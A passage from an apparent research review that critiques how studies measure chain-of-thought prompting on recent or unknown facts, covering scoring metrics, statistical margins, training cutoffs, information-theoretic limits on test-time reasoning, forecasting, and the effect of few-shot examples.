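Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini with few-shot CoT scored 43.0% on exact match and 3.2% on token F1 on the revised CuQA. This combination looks impossible at first. An answer identical to the reference has an F1 of 1, so the average F1 should never be lower than the exact match score.

This is because they replaced exact match with a looser containment test, which allows for the different ways models word their answers. Their footnote describes searching for the model's answer inside the reference, but the scores make sense only if they searched for the reference inside the model's answer. The table shows the effect with invented answers to "Which country hosted the 49th G7 summit?", where the reference is "Japan".

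| Answer | Contains "Japan" | Token F1 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | 1.00 | Yes |
| The G7 countries take turns to host the summit. Germany hosted the 48th summit in 2022, and Japan was next in the rotation. So the answer is Japan | Yes | 0.07 | Yes |
| The G7 countries take turns to host the summit. Germany hosted the 48th summit in 2022, and either Japan or Italy was next in the rotation. So the answer is Italy | Yes | 0.06 | No |
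| Italy | No | 0.00 | No |

The second answer has 28 words, and the reference has one. Its recall is 1/1 and its precision is 1/28, so F1 = 2 × (1/28) × 1 / (1/28 + 1) = 0.07. GPT-4o-mini's real answers must have been about this long. Even if every answer that failed the containment test had an F1 of zero, those that passed would have an average F1 of 3.2 / 43.0 = 7.4%. That implies an average of at least 26 words for each word of the reference. Wang and colleagues probably scored the whole response, including the reasoning, instead of just the text after "So the answer is".

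Each measure has its own bias. F1 penalises every word of reasoning, while containment rewards long responses, because a model that does not know the answer may name several candidates and get credit if one of them is right. Containment is especially risky for yes/no questions, because a program that compares letters rather than whole words will find "no" inside "not" and "know". Between direct answering and few-shot CoT, GPT-4o-mini's containment score rose by 14.0 points, its F1 fell by 16.2 and its judged accuracy rose by 4.4. Judged accuracy is the most believable of the three, since a judge can look for the final answer and ignore the rest.

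Strict formatting rules can also create a gap. On HotpotQA, Ariel and colleagues first counted only answers inside the required box, which gave 41.8% for requested answers and 51.5% for forced ones. When they also accepted correct answers outside the box, the requested score rose to 49.3% and the forced score stayed the same, so most of the gap came from formatting.

### How large a gap chance can produce

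A different set of 500 questions of the same kind would give slightly different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For GPT-4o-mini's 46% accuracy on 500 CuQA questions, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

The difference between two such scores has a larger standard error than either score, because both vary. If each method had answered a separate set of questions, that error would be √2 × 2.2, or about 3.2 points. By the usual 95% standard, a gap would need to be about twice that, 6.2 points, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

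The revised *Self-DC* makes twelve comparisons with direct answering under judged accuracy, and only three gaps exceed the margin of 6.2 points. All three are losses for GPT-3.5-turbo-1106. It lost 24.6 points on CuQA and 10.8 on FreshQA with few-shot CoT, and 11.0 on CuQA with generate-then-read. GPT-4o-mini's 4.4-point gain on CuQA with few-shot CoT is larger than one standard error but could easily be due to chance. The other eight gaps are 2.4 points or less. The first version had 253 CuQA questions, which gives a margin of about eight points on that dataset. Only GPT-3.5-turbo-1106's 14.6-point loss with few-shot CoT exceeds it.

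Zero-shot CoT lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on CuQA by 0.4 points, with a margin of error of 6.2 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 6.6 points to a gain of 5.8. The experiment rules out gains as large as those in arithmetic but not modest ones, so it does not prove that the methods perform equally well.

A paired test would be more sensitive because both methods answered the same questions. Questions that both methods got right or both got wrong don't show which method is better, so a paired test uses only those that one method got right and the other got wrong. If b is the number that only CoT got right, c is the number that only direct answering got right, and n is the total number of questions, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

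GPT-4o-mini answered 254 CuQA questions correctly with few-shot CoT and 232 directly, a difference of 22 questions, or 4.4 percentage points. Whether chance could easily explain that gain depends on how many questions only one method answered correctly, which cannot be worked out from the published totals. If there were 50 such questions, 36 answered correctly by CoT and 14 by direct answering, the standard error would be 1.4 points. The gain would be about three times that, which chance would rarely produce. If there were 200, split 111 to 89, the standard error would be 2.8 points and the gain could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues mention a t-test at the 5% level but do not report its result for this comparison.

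These calculations treat the questions as independent, which makes the comparisons look slightly more reliable than they are. One event may affect more than one question in CuQA, since the hard questions are built from easier ones. The calculations also leave out the effect of prompt wording. Ariel and colleagues averaged over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, while *Self-DC* used one prompt for each method.

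The main result from FreshQA is better supported. With CoT, PaLM gained 29.7 points on roughly 140 questions that test older knowledge (unpaired standard error 5.7 points) and 1.7 points on those that test newer knowledge (2.1 points). The gains differ by 28 points, more than four times the difference's standard error of about six points.

### Facts that the models may already have had

The table lists events from the example questions and demonstrations in *Self-DC*. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page gives a cutoff of 1 September 2021 for the GPT-3.5 models, well before all of these events. Its *GPT-4o mini* page gives 1 October 2023, which is later than many of them. Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-4 Turbo, so the April 2023 cutoff that OpenAI gave for that model has little bearing on the CuQA results.

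| Event | Date in 2023 | Compared with GPT-4o-mini's cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 49th G7 summit | May | Before |
| FIFA Women's World Cup | 20 July to 20 August | Before |
| Trilateral pact between the United States, Japan and South Korea | 18 August | Before |
| Singapore's presidential election | 1 September | Before |
| Rugby World Cup | 8 September to 28 October | Final was after |
| First AI Safety Summit | November | After |

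GPT-4o-mini could therefore have learned the facts behind a large part of CuQA, though a date before the cutoff does not prove that it did. Its direct accuracy was 12.2 points higher than GPT-3.5-turbo-1106's. Some of this gap may come from newer knowledge, and some from better reasoning or luckier guesses. When Wang and colleagues retrieved documents once for each question, accuracy on FreshQA rose by 24.0 points for GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 and 10.4 for GPT-4o-mini. We would expect this difference if GPT-4o-mini already knew more of the facts.

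FreshQA was not designed to include only questions beyond a model's knowledge, and GPT-4o-mini may know the answers to most of them. Wang and colleagues count 279 of the 600 questions with answers from before 2022, 131 from 2022, 143 from 2023 and 47 from 2024. At least 410 of these answers predate GPT-4o-mini's cutoff. The counts are only approximate for the revised experiment, which used a later edition of FreshQA but repeated the figures from the first version.

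The answer to a question about an event after the cutoff can also depend on a fact from before it. One CuQA question asks whether the host of the 2023 Women's World Cup is the country with the Great Barrier Reef, Uluru and the Sydney Opera House. FIFA chose Australia and New Zealand as hosts in 2020, so even the GPT-3.5 models could have learned this. Wang and colleagues present the question as one made of two known parts, although they built the dataset to contain unknown ones. Their introductory example, which asks whether the US president in 2024 was the same person as in 2018, has the same weakness. Joe Biden's four-year term began in January 2021, so a model with data from that year could answer correctly.

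The few-shot CoT prompt also reveals the World Cup answer, because one of its worked examples states that Australia and New Zealand hosted the 2023 tournament, the only recent fact the question needs. A model could answer correctly by copying this fact, and the result would look like a benefit of reasoning. It is unclear how many other questions overlap with the examples in this way.

### What a sound comparison would control

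A sound comparison would choose questions by the date when the answer became known, not the date of the event. That date should fall some months after the latest cutoff of any model in the test, because stated cutoffs are not exact. CuQA's questions about the last weeks of 2023 could be a starting point for testing the models in *Self-DC*. The test also needs similar questions about older facts, as in FreshQA, to show that the CoT prompt works when the model has the information. Any demonstrations should use unrelated facts.

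Researchers should test each model with both kinds of direct prompt, one that asks for a direct answer and one that begins the answer for the model, because forcing an answer can change more than the amount of reasoning. In the experiment by Ariel and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote any working on MATH-500 when asked for a direct answer, yet its accuracy rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when they began the answer for it. The CoT prompt should leave room to reason and not ask for only a few words. Researchers should extract the final answer from every response and score it by the same rule, count abstentions separately from errors, and estimate how often a guess would be right.

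Detecting a smaller effect takes more questions. Measuring a difference to within two percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 4,800 questions per method if each method has its own set. With a shared set and a paired test, about 1,900 are enough if the methods disagree on a fifth of the questions, and fewer if they disagree less often.

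## How accurate an answer can be when the fact is missing

Test-time scaling means giving a model more computation when it answers, usually by letting it reason for longer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) use information theory to set an upper limit on how much this can help. They argue that reasoning can only rework what the model has already stored, so it can't supply a fact that was absent from the training data. Comparing prompts can't establish such a limit, because it only measures how much reasoning helped on a particular set of questions.

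### Facts that follow no pattern

The argument is simplest for facts like birthdays, which can't be inferred from anything else about a person. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call these arbitrary facts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

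Zhao and colleagues use a simplified version of this definition. Each question has one correct answer, which is equally likely to be any of a finite set of possible answers. The answers to different questions are independent, so learning a thousand other birthdays does not help with this one.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often a model will lack such facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. The estimate builds on a statistical method of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. It applies to a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to be a useful assistant.

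### Why reasoning adds no information

The argument is about how the correct answer gets from the world into the model, and then into the model's reply. The table shows what each symbol means for a question about someone's birthday.

| Symbol | Meaning | Birthday example |
|---|---|---|
| c | The prompt | "What is this person's birthday?" |
| m | The number of possible answers | 366, including 29 February |
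| A | The correct answer | The person's real birthday |
| p̂ | The trained model, whose weights no longer change | DeepSeek-V3 |
| k | The number of times the method queries the model | 1 for a single chain of thought |
| T with subscript k (written T_k) | The transcript of all k queries and responses | The model's reasoning |
| R̂ | The final answer | "15 June" |

A method of this kind sends the model a query, reads the response and may use it to write another query. After k rounds, it turns the transcript into a final answer. This description covers chain-of-thought prompting, sampling many answers and choosing the most common one, and reading the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer. It excludes any method that consults an outside source, such as a search engine.

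Under these rules, the correct answer can affect the final answer by only one route:

A → p̂ → T_k → R̂

The real birthday may have appeared in the training data and so affected the model. The model then produces the transcript, which determines the final answer.

Mutual information, written I(A; X), measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about A. With 366 equally likely dates, learning the exact birthday provides log₂ 366 = 8.5 bits of information. Learning only the month provides about 3.6 bits, and learning something unrelated provides none. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that information about A can't increase along the chain:

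I(A; R̂) ≤ I(A; T_k) ≤ I(A; p̂)

All three quantities are for a given prompt c. To prove the right-hand part, Zhao and colleagues look at each round of the exchange. The query depends only on the prompt and the earlier text, and the response depends only on the model and the query. The real birthday can affect these steps only through the model, so the transcript can't contain more information about it than the model does. The left-hand part holds because the final answer depends only on the prompt, the transcript and perhaps some random choices.

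Photo editing has a similar limit. Software may bring out a number plate that the camera recorded faintly, but it can't recover one that was outside the frame.

The proof also assumes that the prompt does not contain the answer, so the limit does not rule out gains from adding it, as Wang and colleagues did with their demonstration about the 2023 Women's World Cup.

### From information to accuracy

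Fano's inequality converts a limit on information into a limit on accuracy. It gives the lowest possible probability of error, counting an abstention as an error:

Pr(R̂ ≠ A) ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂) + log 2) / log m

If a model has no information about a birthday, I(A; p̂) is zero and the probability of error is at least 1 − log 2 / log 366 = 1 − 0.693 / 5.903 = 0.883. The model can't be right more than about 12% of the time, however long it reasons.

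The true limit on accuracy is much lower than 12%. An answer that carries no information about the birthday has a 1 in 366 chance of matching it, so a model that always answers will be wrong 99.7% of the time. The table compares Fano's limit with the error rate from guessing, for a model with no information about the correct answer.

| Question | Possible answers | Minimum error from Fano's inequality | Error from guessing |
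|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Month of birth | 12 | 72.1% | 91.7% |
| A pair of G7 countries | 21 | 77.2% | 95.2% |
| Birthday | 366 | 88.3% | 99.7% |
| A four-digit code | 10,000 | 92.5% | 99.99% |

For a yes/no question, the inequality gives a minimum error rate of 1 − log 2 / log 2 = 0, so it doesn't rule out any level of accuracy. This results from a simplification in the proof. The proof divides the uncertainty that remains after seeing the model's answer into uncertainty about whether that answer is right, which is at most log 2 (one bit), and uncertainty about which answer is correct if the model was wrong. The formula always uses the full log 2 for the first part, which for a yes/no question is all the uncertainty there is.

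Fano's inequality can also give a bound far above the true limit when a model has partial information. Suppose a model has learned the month of everyone's birthday but not the day. With 3.6 bits of information, the bound on its accuracy is (3.6 + 1) / 8.5 = 54%, but the model can only guess a day in the right month, which succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that knows 42% of birthdays exactly and nothing about the rest also has 3.6 bits on average, yet it gets at least 42% right, so the amount of information limits accuracy but does not determine it.

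By the same reasoning, Zhao and colleagues show that the hallucination rate is at least the answer rate minus the highest possible accuracy. If a model with no information answers every birthday question, at least 88% of its responses are false. If it answers 30% of them, the minimum is 18%. Information theory doesn't determine how often the model will answer, and Zhao and colleagues treat this as an empirical question.

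### When more reasoning helps

Zhao and colleagues call a question information-limited if the model has too little information about the answer, and compute-limited if the model has enough information but has not fully used it. More reasoning can help only with compute-limited questions.

Counting letters is a compute-limited task, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word one letter at a time and correctly counted one D.

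To compare the two situations with the same model, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. One question asks for the title of a 1980s animated film, identified only by a 2023 article about its allegorical theme. The only clue to the article's author is that someone with the same name once received an architecture medal. A model may well have learned about the film, but it is unlikely to have learned which article the question refers to.

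When GPT-5-mini could search, more test-time computation raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered its hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. The share of questions it declined to answer fell only from 42.2% to 39.0%, so the improvement did not come mainly from answering more often. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its hallucination rate by more than 10 percentage points.

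The theory predicts this, since search results can contain information that the model's weights do not. But a model that works for longer can also search for more evidence, and that alone could explain the gain. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model got better at reasoning about a given set of documents. Giving it the same documents at every level of reasoning would separate the two effects.

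One model may need only more reasoning to answer a question, while another lacks the necessary fact. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5's accuracy rose from 20.1% with almost no reasoning to 41.4% with a low level of reasoning. Its hallucination rate fell from 24.5% to 14.9%, so it was not simply guessing more often. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 3.8% without reasoning and 3.3% with it. The likely reason is that GPT-5 had stored many facts that it could reach only by reasoning, while Qwen3-8B had never learned most of them. Reasoning for even longer usually brought little further gain in the 14 models they tested.

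### Why models get unknown questions right

If a model has no information about an answer, its expected accuracy is the chance of guessing correctly. Kalai and colleagues point out that under the usual scoring, where a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The direct prompt in *Self-DC* does not mention the option to abstain.

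Guessing works best on yes/no questions. Wang and colleagues ask whether the first AI Safety Summit took place in an African country. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 54 are African, so "no" would be right 72% of the time if the host were a member chosen at random. A model that has also learned where most AI companies are based can justifiably give "no" a higher probability.

When the possible answers are not equally likely, Zhao and colleagues replace log m in the numerator of Fano's inequality with H(A), the entropy of the correct answer. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and it falls as one answer becomes more likely than the others. If "no" is right 90% of the time, H(A) is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for even odds. A model can reach 90% accuracy in this case by always answering "no", even with no information about the particular event.

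Known facts can also reduce the number of possible answers. For the CuQA question about the trilateral pact, a model that knows the seven G7 members has 21 possible pairs to choose from, so a random guess has a 4.8% chance of being right. The chance would be far lower if the model had to pick a pair from all the countries in the world.

An old answer may also still be correct, as Vu and colleagues illustrate with the repeated Emmy wins of *Succession*. A model that repeats what it learned will do well on facts that change slowly. For example, if a quarter of companies replaced their chief executive each year, a year-old list would still be right for the other three-quarters.

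These sources of luck can add up to a high score. Suppose that a model knows none of the answers to 100 questions, of which 40 are yes/no questions and 60 ask for a name or a date. If it guesses correctly on half of the yes/no questions and 1% of the others, its expected accuracy is:

(40 × 0.50 + 60 × 0.01) / 100 = 20.6%

The table shows how the result changes with the share of yes/no questions and the success rate of guesses on them.

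| Share of yes/no questions | Expected accuracy if half of yes/no guesses are right | Expected accuracy if 70% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8% | 14.8% |
| 40% | 20.6% | 28.6% |
| 60% | 30.4% | 42.4% |

In the first version of *Self-DC*, direct answering scored between 25% and 31% on CuQA. Guessing on yes/no questions could account for all of this if they made up about 50% to 61% of the set and the models got half of them right. If the models got 70% of them right, a share of 35% to 43% would be enough. Wang and colleagues don't report the share, so we can't tell how much of the score came from guessing.

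Two prompts could also differ in accuracy only because they lead to different patterns of guessing. If the correct answer to 70% of the yes/no questions is "no", a model that always answers "no" will be right 70% of the time. A model that answers "no" to a random 70% of the questions and "yes" to the rest will be right only 58% of the time, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If these questions made up 40% of the dataset, total accuracy would differ by 4.8 points, although neither set of answers relied on any knowledge of the individual events.

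This is slightly more than the 4.4 points GPT-4o-mini gained on CuQA with few-shot CoT. To tell whether something similar happened there, researchers would need to report accuracy on yes/no questions separately, and how often the model answered "yes" under each prompt.

### Facts that a model can work out from others

This argument assumes that other facts give no clue to the answer, which is its main weakness when applied to real questions. A model that learned related facts may have information about a fact missing from its training data, in which case I(A; p̂) is above zero. The data-processing inequality still holds, because reasoning never adds information to a fixed model, but reasoning may help the model use the information it has.

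FreshQA includes the question of whether Virginia Woolf's novel about the Ramsay family is in the public domain in the United States. The novel, *To the Lighthouse*, entered the public domain in 2023. A model whose training data end in 2021 could still work this out if it knew the book's publication year (1927), the US copyright term for books from that time (until the end of the 95th year after publication), and today's date. The question is compute-limited for a model that has all three pieces of information, even though the novel entered the public domain after the cutoff.

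Zhao and colleagues describe questions like this with the formula A = f(c, K), where K is the background knowledge the question requires and f is the reasoning that turns it into an answer. Reasoning can help with f but can't supply missing parts of K. Whether chain-of-thought prompting should help with a recent event therefore depends on how much the model can infer about the event from older facts, not just on its date.

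### Forecasting after the cutoff

Forecasting questions test this directly, because a model can't have learned the outcome of an event after its cutoff but may know facts that make one outcome more likely. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answering with CoT on yes/no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. It used 201 questions whose outcomes became known before the earliest cutoff of any model tested, and 276 whose outcomes became known after the latest cutoff.

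The nine models included three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1). The other six were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and two open-weight models from OpenAI. Li and colleagues asked each model for a probability on every question three times and averaged the three.

The forecasts were scored with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

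CoT improved the forecasts for questions resolved after the cutoffs and worsened them for questions resolved before. Li and colleagues think that a model answering directly can recall an outcome it has learned, and that writing out its reasoning disrupts this recall. For later events the model has no outcome to recall, so reasoning from other evidence does not have this drawback.

This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Another possibility is that reasoning leads a model to treat a past event as uncertain. Suppose a model correctly recalls that an event happened and gives it a 95% chance when answering directly. If reasoning about how rarely such events occur then lowers the forecast to 80%, the score worsens from 0.0025 to 0.04, even though the model has lost no information.

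Li and colleagues also tried telling the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. This closed 48% of the gap between the two sets of questions, so the models still benefited from outcomes they were supposed to ignore. Adding CoT to this instruction raised the gap only slightly, from 0.086 to 0.097 for reasoning models and from 0.064 to 0.067 for the others.

Other results support the view that the models remembered the earlier outcomes. The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243, so the later questions were not much harder. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before the cutoff they give for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better when neither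 model could have known the outcome.

The division by date may not be perfect. One example of a later question is whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose listed cutoff is January 2025, made a forecast for this question, and its reasoning mentions a report from 25 November 2024 that a deal was close. The model may therefore have had more information about this event than the label suggests.

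The average of 0.24 on later questions is only slightly better than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. That score may not require any knowledge of the individual events. If 40% of the questions resolved as "yes", a forecaster who gave every event a 40% chance would also score 0.24.

A forecast can score poorly even when the reasoning behind it is sound, because the outcome may still be uncertain. One question asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that countries had been signing at a rate of about one a month. If signings occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a given month is 1 − e⁻¹ = 63%. The model forecast 67%, but no country signed, so it scored 0.45 (lower is better). Even if 63% was exactly right, a forecaster who always gave it on such questions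 would average 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

### Other tests of prompts for forecasting

In a larger test of prompts, the effect of CoT was too small to distinguish from chance. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a control that asked only for a probability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each answered 100 yes/no questions that resolved in December 2024, at least several months after each model's cutoff. The table shows how some of the prompts changed the Brier score; negative numbers mean better forecasts.

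| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think about how often such events occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| CoT | −0.011 |
| Few-shot prompting | +0.007 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant after a correction for the number of prompts, and both made the forecasts worse. The gain from CoT was about two standard errors, which would be fairly strong evidence if CoT had been the only prompt tested. But among 37 prompts with no real effect, about two would show a change this large by chance.

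The comparison may also understate the effect of reasoning. The control prompt included instructions for formatting the forecast but no instruction to answer immediately, and the 2,000-token limit left plenty of room to reason. Some of the "direct" answers may therefore have contained reasoning, as in the mathematics experiments of Ariel and colleagues.

The prompts that did most harm also moved the models' forecasts further from 50%. The average distance was 13.4 percentage points with the control prompt, 17.2 with CoT, 17.5 with the prompt to propose, evaluate and select, and 19.9 with Bayesian reasoning. More extreme forecasts improve accuracy only if the model has the information to justify them. When an event has a 60% chance of happening, forecasting 80% instead of 60% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.28. CoT and the prompt to propose, evaluate and select moved forecasts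 away from 50% by almost the same amount but had very different effects on accuracy, so more extreme forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

The questions also varied in how much a model could infer. One asked whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024. A model could confidently answer "no" based on the state of the war months earlier. Another asked whether the average temperature at a French airport would be higher on 15 December than on 8 December. Old information is little help there, so the answer is close to an arbitrary fact. The models' forecasts were closer to 50% on questions from sources of economic and financial data than on those from Metaculus, Wikipedia and Polymarket, a prediction market.

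Schoenegger and colleagues then tested combinations of prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No prompt reliably improved the forecasts.

Models can forecast well in some conditions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that leading models made small errors and gave probabilities close to how often events occurred. It also reports that the models' inaccurate recall of what they know and the choice of sources they received limited their forecasts. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding news to the prompt improved some forecasts and worsened others, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events.

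## What examples in the prompt can and cannot teach

The first version of *Self-DC* suggested that few-shot CoT failed to help consistently because models reason and learn from examples poorly when a question is beyond their knowledge. This explanation isn't needed for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because even a model that learned perfectly from the examples would still have to guess a birthday it didn't know. Examples do change how models answer factual questions, though, and several experiments have varied them to find out what models learn from them.

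### What a model takes from a demonstration

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, prompted the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with "Peter Grünberg was born in". The model named a city before giving the physicist's correct birth year, 1939. After two examples that ended in a year, it gave 1939 immediately, even when the years in the examples were wrong or the people were invented, such as "Author-1". The examples showed the model what kind of answer to give.

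The accuracy of the examples did matter when the prompt left out the words "was born in" and contained only pairs of names and years. The model then had to infer the question from the examples. It answered 1939 after four correct pairs, but 2007 after a single pair or four pairs with three wrong years, and 2022 after four pairs with invented people.

These are single responses, but a larger test on 12 types of fact also separates the question from the answer format. Bare pairs got four models to produce 61% of the facts, and prompts written by people got 45%. When the models only had to choose from 100 possible answers, which made the format irrelevant, the figures were 78% and 71%. The advantage shrank from 16 points to 7, so much of it probably came from showing the models how to answer.

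The idea that examples mainly identify a task goes back to *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). The paper tested six language models, each with two ways of scoring the possible answers, on 26 datasets. The tasks all had a fixed set of options, such as labelling a review positive or negative. Replacing the correct labels in a prompt's 16 examples with random ones lowered scores by no more than about five points, with average drops of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

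Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences reduced most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. Examples that didn't pair texts with labels were about as useful as no examples, or worse.

Min and colleagues concluded that the models had learned in training how texts and labels correspond, and that the examples helped them apply what they had learned. They warned that examples may not work where a model has not learned the correspondence. An unknown fact is such a case, because the model has never learned which answer belongs to the question.

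Later work limited the finding about random labels. In an update, Min and colleagues cite research in which reversing the labels, rather than randomising them, substantially lowered accuracy. They also cite a study of CoT demonstrations for tasks such as mathematics problems, in which reasoning taken from a different problem seriously harmed performance, while wrong equations did less harm than expected. A worked example may therefore teach a procedure even if some of its details are false. Min and colleagues did not test tasks in which a model writes its own answer, but they guessed that the examples might not need correct answers there either.

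### Examples with wrong answers

That guess was wrong for open-domain questions. In *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced a share of the answers in the pool they drew demonstrations from. Some replacements were plausible but false answers written by GPT-4, and others were irrelevant outputs from a different task. The table gives exact match scores, in percent, for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with randomly chosen demonstrations.

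| Wrong answers in the pool | Natural Questions, plausible | Natural Questions, irrelevant | WebQuestions, plausible | WebQuestions, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.5 | 14.5 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| 20% | 12.0 | 11.0 | 18.3 | 15.2 |
| 40% | 9.7 | 7.4 | 15.9 | 10.4 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 4.2 | 13.5 | 4.8 |

Irrelevant answers in the examples lowered accuracy more than plausible but false ones. Gao and colleagues think this is because a plausible answer still helps the model recognise the task. A false city, for example, shows that the question calls for a city. But plausible answers also lowered accuracy considerably, so the model learned more from the examples than the type of answer.

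One reason is that models copy answers from the demonstrations. In an example from a science dataset, the model had to name the smallest structural units of living things, and the demonstration asked for the smallest unit of an organ. When the demonstration's answer was "cells", the model answered "cells". When that answer was changed to "tissues" or "Earth", the model gave the new answer instead.

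Copying answers from the demonstrations can also raise a score. When all the demonstrations had correct answers, choosing the ones most similar to each question raised accuracy from 14.5% to 20.3% on Natural Questions and from 20.4% to 30.2% on WebQuestions. Some of this gain may come from demonstrations whose answers also fit the new question, though Gao and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. Such a demonstration would supply a fact rather than teach the model how to answer, as the *Self-DC* demonstration does by revealing the hosts of the 2023 Women's World Cup.

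False examples in a prompt can stop a model from producing facts it has. In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found TriviaQA questions that Llama-2-7B answered correctly in at least four of five samples. Before each question, they then put three question-answer pairs that were either true or slightly false, such as one giving helium as the element with the symbol H. They collected at least 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly after true pairs but whose correct answers dropped in the model's ranking after false ones.

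The false pairs may not account for the whole effect, because the prompt also changed the label "answer" to "wrong answer". A model that followed this label would give a false answer because the label called for one. The experiment shows that a prompt can hide a model's knowledge, but not how much of the effect came from the examples.

### Examples the model knows and examples it does not

An example in the prompt can be correct but concern something the model never learned. In *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) suspected that such examples would encourage a model to make up plausible answers, while examples about things it had learned would encourage it to retrieve answers from its memory.

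The experiment used three datasets of questions with several correct answers, and sorted candidate examples for the prompt by how well the model answered them. The model got none of the answers right for "unknown" examples, roughly half for "half-known" ones and all of them for "known" ones. On QUEST, the "known" group had to consist of the highest-scoring examples instead. Each prompt contained five examples from one group, or five random ones. The examples were chosen to be about equally similar to other questions in the dataset, because similarity alone can raise a score.

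The table gives F1 scores for Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5. F1 here compares lists of whole answers, so precision is the share of the model's answers that are in the reference list, and recall is the share of reference answers that the model gave.

| Dataset and model | Random | Unknown | Half-known | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 2 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
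| QAMPARI, Llama 2 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| QAMPARI, GPT-3.5 | 15.0 | 14.8 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| QUEST, Llama 2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| QUEST, GPT-3.5 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

The abstract states that unknown examples lower performance, but the results are less clear. Known examples beat unknown ones in four of the six comparisons, and the two never differed by more than 1.1 points. Half-known examples did best in all six, but by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that a mixture encourages the model both to use its knowledge and to make educated guesses, but they did not measure guessing. The mixture also did best on GSM8K, where Llama 2 scored 36.4% with it, 33.1% with problems it had got wrong and 32.0% with problems it had got right. Recalling facts is not the main difficulty in school mathematics, so the mixture's advantage may have little to do with factual memory.

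A second experiment kept the questions the same and showed only one of the correct answers to each, such as a famous or an obscure US president. The models did better when the examples showed answers to which they assigned higher probability. This supports the idea that familiar answers help, but Lee and colleagues did not report separate scores for test questions beyond the model's knowledge, so we can't tell whether familiar answers help with facts a model lacks.

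They also found that demonstrations change the style of a model's answers much more than they improve its accuracy. When the demonstrations listed their answers alphabetically, Llama 2 put 94% of neighbouring answers in alphabetical order, compared with 51% to 59% when the lists were in random order. It also gave about 1.5 more answers per question, but its F1 score on AmbigQA rose only from 20.0 to 20.3.

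### Examples that show the model declining

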